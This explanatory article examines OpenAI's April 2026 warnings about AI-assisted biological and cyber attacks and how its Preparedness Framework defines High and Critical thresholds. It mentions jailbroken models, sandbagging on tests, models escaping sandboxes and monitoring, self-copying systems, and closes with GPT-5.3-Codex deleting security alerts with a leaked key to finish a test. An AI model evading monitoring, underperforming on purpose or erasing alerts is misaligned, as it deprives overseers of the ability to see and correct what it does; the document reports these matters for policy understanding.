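# OpenAI's April 2026 warnings on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the Preparedness Framework thresholds behind them

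## What did OpenAI warn of in April 2026, and what did it tell lawmakers?

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. The skills that let these models find software bugs or plan vaccine experiments can also help someone break into a hospital's network or plan experiments meant to cause harm. In April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that cyberattacks and biological attacks using AI were becoming a practical concern. The same month, OpenAI briefed congressional committees, the White House and several government agencies on its newest models.

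OpenAI already had a written policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas of ability, called Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up the building of better AI). An area qualifies only if it could plausibly lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI handles smaller harms by other means.

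Each area has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a High model could "amplify existing pathways" to severe harm, though the increase must be significant to count. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model reaches Critical when it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

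A level is a judgement about what one model can do or help someone do, not a forecast that an attack will happen. It applies only to models that OpenAI builds. Both limits matter when interpreting what Altman said.

### The interview of 6 April

On Monday 6 April, Axios (2026), a Washington news outlet, led its morning newsletter with an interview in which Altman argued that superintelligence, AI that outperforms the smartest humans, was near enough to call for a new social contract. Most of the column was about economics, but it gave cyberattacks and biological attacks as the two most immediate threats Altman saw, and the few phrases it quoted on them were the ones repeated elsewhere. The 22-minute video of the conversation, Axios' *OpenAI’s warning*, includes the questions Altman was answering, and his remarks on both threats read rather differently in that context.

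Altman expected "significant threats we have to mitigate" from cyberattacks within the next year. Later in the interview, Axios co-founder Mike Allen said he had been hearing from AI companies that there could well be a world-shaking cyberattack that year, and that Altman seemed to agree. "I think that's totally possible," Altman answered. He said that avoiding one would take a great deal of work by security companies, the major platforms and governments, using AI to secure their own systems quickly. Allen supplied the term "world-shaking" and the deadline. Altman agreed that such an attack was possible, but gave no probability and named no model that would cause it.

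Altman expected AI models to become very good at helping people do advanced biology, which would lead to cures, but he also expected someone to try to misuse them. This seemed manageable to him for now because the strongest models were controlled by "pretty responsible companies" that could train them to behave and run classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. He worried about what would happen once there were "incredibly capable open source models" that are good at biology. Anyone can download such a model and run it outside its maker's controls. Discussing these models, Altman said the threat of terrorist groups trying to create novel pathogens was "no longer a theoretical thing", or would not be for much longer.

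The newsletter left out the open-source step. It described terrorist groups using "the models", which most readers will have taken to mean products from OpenAI and its rivals. *Sam Altman says superintelligent AI already penetrating economy, US must prepare now*, an account of the same interview by the Korean outlet Digital Today, includes the step, and it is clear in the video. The omission matters a great deal when comparing the warning with the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI cannot apply its safeguards to a model that someone else has given away. The warning and the framework are still connected. If abilities spread quickly from the leading laboratories to open models, as OpenAI argued later that month, then what its models can do now is a fair guide to what open models will later be able to do on anyone's laptop or rented server.

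Altman mentioned the framework by name. He told Allen that the main areas "we currently track in our preparedness framework" were cybersecurity and bio, and seemed about to name more but stopped there. He did not mention the High or Critical levels, or say which level the coming models would reach. He came closest to forecasting their capabilities when he described the useful work they might do. He said the next generation would be "a very significant step forward", and that scientists who credited GPT-5.4, then the current model, with small discoveries might credit its successors with the most important discovery of their decade. A single programmer, he said, might do the work of a whole team. One can infer that a model with those skills would also be better at attacking networks or designing organisms, but Altman did not say so. When Allen asked which gap between companies and government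 had to close that year, Altman picked cybersecurity and added biosecurity.

Axios noted in the same column that Altman has every reason to talk up the technology while raising money, and disclosed that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.

### The policy paper of the same day

The interview accompanied a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Goldman's Fortune article, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a* (2026), reports that OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the paper and that its real audience was Washington policymakers. OpenAI first posted the announcement page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), on 6 April. The page now shows the date 9 June because OpenAI updated it after receiving more than 400 responses.

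The paper discusses biological and cyber risk briefly and in mild terms. Cyber Daily, an Australian trade publication, quoted the central sentence: "Some systems may be misused for cyber or biological harm." That sentence appears in a passage on new vulnerabilities that AI may bring, and the next one is about pressure on emotional wellbeing, including that of young people. "May be misused" is a much weaker claim than the one Altman made the same morning, and it comes with no date.

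The proposals are more informative. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's own summary, lists eleven ideas for the economy and nine for what it calls a resilient society. Several of the nine bear on the two dangers:

- tools, and markets for tools, that detect and prevent misuse of AI in fields such as cyber and bio;
- audits, before and after release, for a narrow set of highly capable models that pose national security risks;
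- "containment playbooks", or coordinated plans for limiting the damage from a dangerous or uncontrolled system;
- a system through which companies tell the authorities about failures, misuse and near-misses;
- an international network of AI institutes to share information on risks and respond to crises.

The audit proposal most resembles the Preparedness Framework here, because it also depends on a threshold above which a model needs special treatment. OpenAI did not define that threshold in its summary. It wrote of preparing for a future in which some models would need such audits, but did not say whether these would include models at High or only those at Critical. The containment idea relates to a passage that Axios singled out as the most chilling in the paper, about AI systems that "cannot be easily recalled" because they act on their own and can copy themselves. That danger comes more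 from the AI itself than from a terrorist using it.

OpenAI called all of this "early and exploratory", which is fair. It gave Congress a policy agenda to discuss but added little to the interview's warnings about biology and cyberattacks.

### The briefings

On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for vetted defenders that it had trained to be more permissive with security work. OpenAI explained the timing by saying it was preparing for "increasingly more capable models from OpenAI over the next few months", in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted in his blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*.

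OpenAI then demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 people who do cyber defence for federal agencies, at an event in Washington on 21 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told them that its approach to access would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, talked about working with departments to pick the most important uses and sharing intelligence about threats. OpenAI was also talking to state governments, and that week it began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could apply for access. Reuters relayed the Axios report on 22 April, the day it appeared, but said it could not verify it independently.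 On Axios' account, the sessions were at least as much about signing up users as about warning of risks.

On Thursday 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the company gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Its rival Anthropic, which had withheld its own model, Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, gave a separate classified briefing the same day. The main account is Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, which relies on one unnamed committee aide for nearly everything it reports about the substance of the briefings. The aide described "proactive engagement" on recent developments in frontier models and their implications for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The briefings also touched on a White House memo that accused China of "industrial-scale"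 campaigns to distill American models by training copies on their output. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and one with the White House.

OpenAI has not published its slides or remarks, and no public account names the other committees, the officials who attended for the White House, or the people who spoke for OpenAI. The aide's wording leaves it unclear whether the House staff heard about GPT-5.5, which came out that day, or only about GPT-5.4-Cyber, the OpenAI model that Axios mentioned. The aide did not mention biology in the summary, perhaps because nobody raised it, or because the aide was talking to a reporter about cyber models and had no reason to bring it up.

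Other sources confirm that the meeting took place but add almost nothing about its content. CyberScoop, a trade publication, briefly mentioned it as a recent closed briefing in an article on a later session that Anthropic held for members. Much more became public about that later session, including who presented for Anthropic and some of the questions lawmakers asked. In June 2026, the chair of the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee listed briefings with "the leading AI laboratories" among the committee's recent work, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

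Axios's article on the OpenAI briefing also quoted two representatives reacting to a different session that month, on jailbroken models, whose built-in safety limits someone has bypassed. The presenters there showed members how such models could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles called it "rather frightening".

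### What OpenAI put in writing, and the missing threshold

The best evidence of what OpenAI told policymakers that April is *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a nine-page action plan signed by Baker. In it, OpenAI argues that attackers already use AI to write malware, improve phishing and scout targets, and that they do not need the most advanced models to do real harm. It also argues that powerful cyber abilities will not stay inside a few American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and open-source alternatives improve. OpenAI concludes that confining the best models to a handful of approved partners leaves most defenders worse off. It instead proposes "controlled acceleration", which means getting the tools quickly to trusted defenders, with stricter vetting and monitoring for the more powerful or permissive versions.

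In the plan, OpenAI argues for wider access and gives the danger as the reason to hurry. It may have told committee staff the same thing in the closed briefings, that cyberattacks were about to get worse and that its product was part of the answer, but this is a guess based on the public text. The plan does not mention the Preparedness Framework, its High and Critical thresholds, or biological weapons.

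No letter, testimony or news report has come to light in which OpenAI named a threshold to lawmakers in April 2026, though it may have done so privately. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and presumably would have told any staffer who asked about the model's classification, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked. Later exchanges are better documented. In August, the leaders of the cybersecurity subcommittee published their request for a briefing after a security incident involving OpenAI's models, in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). In September, Constantin (2026) reported on what the company had told House Democrats, in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier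 AI* (2026) names cyber offense and biological misuse as concerns, but it dates from 2 June, so it doesn't show what OpenAI said in the April briefings.

The link between warning and threshold therefore has to come from public documents, and the explicit ones predate April 2026. OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that upcoming models would reach High in biology. Axios covered the forecast on 18 June 2025 in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, and Fortune published Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* a day later. These articles were still circulating in April 2026, and a reader who misses the date can easily mistake them for that month's news and credit Altman with naming a level he did not name. The matching forecast for cybersecurity is in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose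 "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025).

Under the Preparedness Framework, helping a novice make a known biological agent counts as High capability, while helping an expert develop a dangerous new one counts as Critical. Taken literally, Altman's warning about terrorists creating novel pathogens is closer to Critical, whereas the June 2025 forecast was about High. However, Altman spoke only of groups that would try, and did not say how good a model would have to be for them to succeed.

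## What do High and Critical mean in biology and cybersecurity?

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines each level in a sentence or two, in a table near the front. The definitions contain no scores or percentages. A model reaches High in biology when a small group of people at OpenAI decide that it fits the description, and their decision depends a good deal on how they interpret a few adjectives.

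### Severe harm and the five criteria

Either half of OpenAI's definition of severe harm (thousands of casualties, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) is enough, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify on cost alone. OpenAI uses this bar, along with four other tests, to choose which abilities to track. A Tracked Category must create a risk that is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the AI's ability to the severe harm;
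- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning that at least one believable account of an attack reaches the bar above;
- net new, meaning out of reach with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that nothing feasible would stop it once it had begun.

Doctors might not notice an epidemic for weeks, and by then they might be unable to contain it, which shows why the last criterion has two parts.

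OpenAI has already used the criteria to exclude some dangers. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lesser list, the Research Categories, partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret that the risk can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion altogether (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), saying that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria but not which ones they failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's earlier Critical level for persuasion described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, and he doubted that any society-wide response could cope with that.

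The definitions of High and Critical for biology and cybersecurity describe a model's abilities and do not include the harm figures. OpenAI can therefore call a model High without showing that it would lead to thousands of deaths. OpenAI links ability to harm in its threat models, which are written accounts of how an attack could happen. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews and approves them.

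### Biology

A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

The High threshold depends mainly on the word "novice," which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the policy's first version, gave the example of someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. The definition covers a huge number of people, though not those with no training. Because the threshold concerns novices, a test in which experienced virologists work faster with a model's help does not by itself put the model at High. In 2023 OpenAI rated that sort of help to experts only Medium.

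The word "known" limits High to threats that already exist. OpenAI's concern at this level is that attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups would become more likely and more frequent because more people could carry them out, even though the weapons would be no worse than before.

"Counterfactual" means that only help a person could not have had otherwise counts. The comparison is fixed at 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so OpenAI cannot argue that a new model is below High because a rival's chatbot, or its own last model, already gives the same help. Other companies' releases matter later, when SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The fixed date also makes the comparison more artificial every year, because researchers running a trial in 2026 have to find people willing to work as if it were 2021.

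OpenAI did not say how much help is "meaningful". If a model raised novices' success rate from 1% to 2%, the rate would double, but most people would hesitate to call the model dangerous on that basis. The text also allows a stricter reading, suggested by the word "enables", in which the novice gets all the way to a working threat and not just closer to one.

In its Biological and Chemical category, OpenAI prioritises the biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. It could in principle underrate a model that was unusually strong in chemistry but ordinary in biology.

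A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most serious class, which includes anthrax and smallpox. OpenAI describes such an agent as one that has high mortality and spreads easily, and estimates that it could cause millions of deaths. OpenAI did not define "expert", and a model would reach Critical much sooner if the term could mean a doctoral student than if it meant only someone like the head of a state weapons laboratory. The definition also has no 2021 baseline, although "enable" implies that the expert could not have succeeded alone.

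The other route is automation. A model is Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Here the agent can be "regulated" rather than new, so a model can be Critical even if it works with a long-known pathogen, provided it meets this test. Taken literally, "full" and "without human intervention" would exclude a robotic laboratory that needed a technician to load samples. The wording covers only biological threats, so a model that made a chemical weapon unaided would not meet this part of the definition.

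The 2025 definitions leave a gap between High and Critical. If a model helps an expert design a new but only moderately dangerous agent, it fits neither level, because High requires a known threat and Critical requires a more dangerous one. In 2023, OpenAI classified this case as High, explaining that even a weak novel threat was an early sign of catastrophic ones to come. SAG would presumably still take such a result seriously.

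The gap affects how to read Altman's remark about terrorist groups and novel pathogens. If a model enabled a group that included an expert to create a pathogen as deadly and contagious as the worst natural ones, the model would be Critical. If the pathogen was new but weak, the model would meet neither definition.

### Cybersecurity

Both biology levels depend partly on who is using the model, while the cybersecurity levels do not mention the user's skill and mostly concern what the model can do by itself. The two areas therefore need different evidence. To show that a model is High in biology, testers have to find out what people achieve with it, but they cannot safely let those people finish the real task. They can test whether a model is High in cybersecurity by running it on a practice network and observing what it does.

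A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The main bottleneck is skilled labour. OpenAI observed in 2023 that carrying out a cyberattack is a scarce skill which people generally learn from experience. The definition gives two ways in which a model could remove the bottleneck:

- by automating whole operations, from start to finish, against "reasonably hardened targets";
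- by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

OpenAI introduced these with "including by", so other ways could count too. A hardened system is one whose owner has installed security updates, closed off unneeded services and set up monitoring. OpenAI did not say how much of this is "reasonable", and a careful local business and a large bank would judge it differently. An operationally relevant vulnerability is presumably a flaw that a real attacker could use, not one that only crashes a program in testing. To reach High this way, a model must be able to exploit such flaws as well as find them. The attacks need not be new, because the harm OpenAI has in mind is a much larger volume of the attacks that already happen, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

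OpenAI also lists a danger to itself. A model that was good at hacking and could work on long tasks without direction might get past the company's own sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitoring, and OpenAI would then be unable to track any other risk. Perhaps for this reason, cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, as the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. Its writer was "moderately worried" about the thresholds, most of all the cyber ones.

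As in biology, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. Without human intervention, it may be able to find flaws and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in the real world. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Nearly every word in this definition narrows it:

- "Functional" rules out a mere demonstration that a flaw exists.
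- "All severity levels" must include the worst flaws, those that hand over control of a machine.
- "Real-world" rules out practice targets.
- "Critical" presumably means systems whose failure would do serious damage. OpenAI mentions military and industrial systems and its own infrastructure.
- "Many" has no number attached to it.

OpenAI's later use of the definition suggests how it interprets these words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra, a model released two days later, had met this threshold. The expert assessments it described were against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so ordinary software that billions of people use can count, even though it is not a power station or a weapons system. OpenAI did not say how many systems Astra had broken into, or how many would have been enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for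 the same model described the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention", since a person could still step in occasionally. A summary for general readers is bound to be looser than the policy, but the difference could decide a close case.

The other way to reach Critical is for the model to devise and execute novel attack strategies, from start to finish, against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". For example, a person might tell it only to stop a company from taking payments. "Novel" is hard to define here, because most attacks combine familiar techniques in a slightly different order. OpenAI's two examples are new zero-days and new methods of command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs the machines they have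 taken over. OpenAI calls novel operations the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. Critical also requires "hardened" targets, while High requires only "reasonably hardened" ones, and the difference between the two is a matter of opinion.

### From a test result to a classification

OpenAI must test any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its safeguards don't already cover. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, and major agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) even if only its staff will use them. It also includes significant changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run it. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose severe risk during development, it also tests a version of the unfinished model. OpenAI's Safety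 Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases.

The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. They use its most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. They also use a version that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI has set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. In biology, the questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include troubleshooting in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company moved to automated tests because it now releases improved models so often.

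Staff compile the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for SAG. SAG can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower and more expensive check on whether the automated results mean what they seem to mean. A deep dive might involve independent evaluators, studies in a real laboratory, or outside experts attacking the model's weak points.

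A model could score above the indicative threshold without SAG finding it High, because SAG has to make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The framework does not list the indicative scores, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes it for saying almost nothing about the tests themselves. Outsiders have to look for these details in the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with each model.

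OpenAI has also used a more cautious standard than the one in the definitions, sometimes treating a model as High without concluding that it has definitely crossed the threshold. In August 2026 it took a similar approach to Critical, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra was at that level. The framework gives some basis for this, because it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much weaker claim than finding that a model has it, so it matters which claim OpenAI made about a given model.

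The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, can accept or reject SAG's advice. It also appoints SAG's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without SAG's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. So Altman, who gave the April warnings, also had final authority inside the company, subject to the board, to decide whether a model had reached the levels that would support his warnings.

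### Why a test result is a lower bound

OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, "rather than a ceiling". A model that fails to break into a test network has failed only with the tools, instructions and time the testers gave it. Someone else may find a better way to use the same model a few months later, without any new training.

The 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework describes a hypothetical scenario in which OpenAI's staff discover a much more effective way of prompting. They now estimate that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, solely because they have learned how to get more out of it.

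A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it among its Research Categories. It plans to either find a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real abilities.

However, the lower bound applies only to the tested task, which may be easier than the real one. A model can answer every question about laboratory technique and still be of little use to someone whose cultures keep dying for reasons they can't describe. The model may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI worried about this with one of its tests of Astra, so it built another from software flaws that became known more recently. SAG therefore has to consider that a high score can overstate the danger and that a low score never proves safety, and the framework gives it no formula for weighing these errors.

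### Two invented cases

Suppose a new model passes the indicative threshold on automated questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and SAG asks for a deep dive. An outside laboratory recruits 60 people who have taken a basic biology course and asks them to carry out a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Half work with textbooks and a search engine, as they might have in 2021. The other half also have a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Three of the 30 people without the model finish the procedure, compared with 14 of the 30 with it.

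SAG would probably call this High because the participants are novices, the procedure is established, the baseline is right and the difference is large. Finishing a harmless exercise doesn't show that someone could create a weapon, which also takes materials, secrecy and persistence, but a more realistic trial would be too dangerous to run. The model would not be Critical on this evidence, because no expert made anything new and people did all the work by hand.

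Now suppose that only five people with the model had finished, compared with three without it. A gap of two people could easily be due to chance. SAG might then find that the model had not crossed the threshold, ask for a larger trial, or recommend treating the model as High to be safe. The definition gives no reason to prefer any of these options.

For cybersecurity, suppose testers build a copy of a medium-sized company's network, with up-to-date software and automatic monitoring, and tell a model to fetch a file from a protected server. The model succeeds in seven attempts out of ten, using known techniques and no human help. This fits High, because the model has automated a whole operation. People could still dispute whether the target was "reasonably hardened", because no security staff were on duty to notice the intrusion and respond.

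The testers gave this model only a goal and it made its own plan, which meets part of the definition of Critical. It falls short because the techniques were familiar and the network was not especially well defended. If it then found an unknown flaw in a little-used document viewer and wrote a working exploit, it would still be High, because that is a zero-day in only one obscure program. If it did the same unaided to a dozen fully updated browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers, and some of the flaws were of the highest severity, SAG would almost certainly have to call it Critical. If it did so to only three, SAG would have to decide whether three counts as "many" under the definition.

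### Changes since December 2023

OpenAI published the first version of the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and described its estimates of the levels as speculative. That version had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The definitions differed as follows.

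| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology | An expert can develop a novel threat, or people with basic training can create a threat | Novices can create known threats, compared with 2021 tools |
| Critical, biology | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all can create a known one, or the model completes the full cycle unaided | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completes the full cycle unaided |
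| High, cybersecurity | The model develops proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks, for example by automating operations against reasonably hardened targets or by finding and exploiting relevant flaws |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Zero-days of all severity levels across all software projects, or novel attacks from a high-level goal | Zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from a high-level goal |

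OpenAI made Critical harder to reach in biology and easier to reach in cybersecurity. In biology, it removed from the Critical definition the case in which a model helps a complete beginner make a known weapon. Such a model would have been Critical in 2023 but is High under the newer text. In cybersecurity, the definition changed from breaking "all software projects", which no model could realistically do, to breaking "many" systems, which is possible. OpenAI seems not to have finished this edit, because its explanation beside the 2025 definition still refers to exploits for "all software". The threshold for High in cybersecurity is probably lower too, because "hardened" became "reasonably hardened".

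OpenAI also changed how it uses the levels. In 2023 it gave each model two scores, one before safeguards and one after, and could release only models whose second score was Medium or below. It later called repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". Since April 2025 a model's level has described what it can do without safeguards, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards in a separate report. OpenAI can therefore release a model that it rates High. It also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions in practice. It no longer promises to test whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubles, and planned releases are now the main trigger for testing.

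OpenAI does not appear to have changed the definitions since then. On 28 May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two policies may define catastrophic risk differently, so a legal filing may not use the same threshold. When OpenAI restated the Critical definition for cybersecurity in August and September 2026, it dropped "tool-augmented" but otherwise kept the 2025 wording.

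On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework but gave no new definitions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023. The 2023 date is about right for the Critical definitions, parts of which OpenAI carried over word for word, but not for the High ones. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer safeguards for training. OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, although it wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached Critical.

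## Which levels did OpenAI say its coming models would reach?

Before April 2026, OpenAI forecast that its coming models would reach the High level in both biology and cybersecurity. It is not known to have forecast Critical before Altman's interview.

### The biology forecast

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the High threshold in biology. Its reasoning model o3, released that April, was still below it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the threshold, but he gave no date.

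Heidecke also said that AI could not yet create "novel, completely unknown" biological threats, and that OpenAI was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". This distinction is directly relevant to what Altman said ten months later, and it is close to the framework's line between High and Critical.

OpenAI's own post was less exact. Its footnote explaining High left out the word "known", so a reader could have thought OpenAI was predicting models that help beginners invent new pathogens. The main text fits Heidecke's account better, because it describes people with minimal expertise who might "recreate" biological threats. OpenAI also acknowledged that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make such weapons.

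ChatGPT agent came out four weeks later, on 17 July. It could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks, and it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI did this as a precaution. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point in a Fortune article (2025).

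OpenAI's reason was that its models had been improving in small steps and were already "on the cusp" of High. No single step looked important, but together they could carry a model over the threshold without anyone noticing the moment. The test results were mixed:

- Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could cost a semi-experienced person months of work and thousands of dollars.
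- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

OpenAI also tested the model for signs of Critical capability. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from the company Signature Science designed scenarios in which the model might help create a new weapon, and they rated none of the results Critical. The model could pull together published work on modifying dangerous agents, but it added little to existing resources when the experts wanted a new threat that was both feasible and dangerous. The results were consistent with Heidecke's distinction, at least for this model.

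OpenAI has not strictly confirmed its June forecast that models would "reach" High. In its system cards up to May 2026, it wrote only that it was treating them as High in biology. Axios made a firmer claim than OpenAI had when it reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate" high.

### The cybersecurity forecast

OpenAI first made its cybersecurity forecast in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, dated 18 November 2025. The company wrote that this new coding model was below the High threshold but that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

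The better-known version came on 10 December, in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). It cited scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI was therefore "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High level. Axios, which saw the post first, reported that coming models were "likely" to pose a high risk. That is stronger than the post's wording, which commits OpenAI only to preparing for the possibility, but it is fair given the November system card.

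OpenAI attributed much of the jump from 27% to 76% to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working coherently after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the ability to work for long periods was the main reason for the warning. He added that defenders would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

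Irregular, a security laboratory that tests models for OpenAI, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better than GPT-5 at attacking systems, and perhaps slightly worse. The newer model solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. It seems to have improved more in how long it can work than in how skilled it is, though Irregular's results may understate its abilities because the laboratory did not make full use of compaction.

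The scoring method also helps explain how a model could get 76% and still fall short of High. In the November system card, OpenAI counted a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. An attacker running thousands of operations needs a model that works nearly every time, because any mistake could get the attacker noticed. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet the criteria for High. It also recommended harder tests and faster work on safeguards, and suggested that OpenAI explore whether cyber harm might arise in ways other than the two in the framework's definition. On 18 December, OpenAI reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.2-Codex in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), again because the model was not consistent enough.

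GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company described three tests that a model had to pass before it would consider the classification:

- capture-the-flag challenges at professional level;
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, which OpenAI used to measure consistency;
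- Cyber Range, OpenAI's own set of simulated networks, in which the model has to plan and carry out an intrusion in several steps.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of these. Its biggest gain was on Cyber Range, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts and then completed the task. OpenAI's testers had exposed the key by mistake, and the model failed that scenario after they fixed the error.

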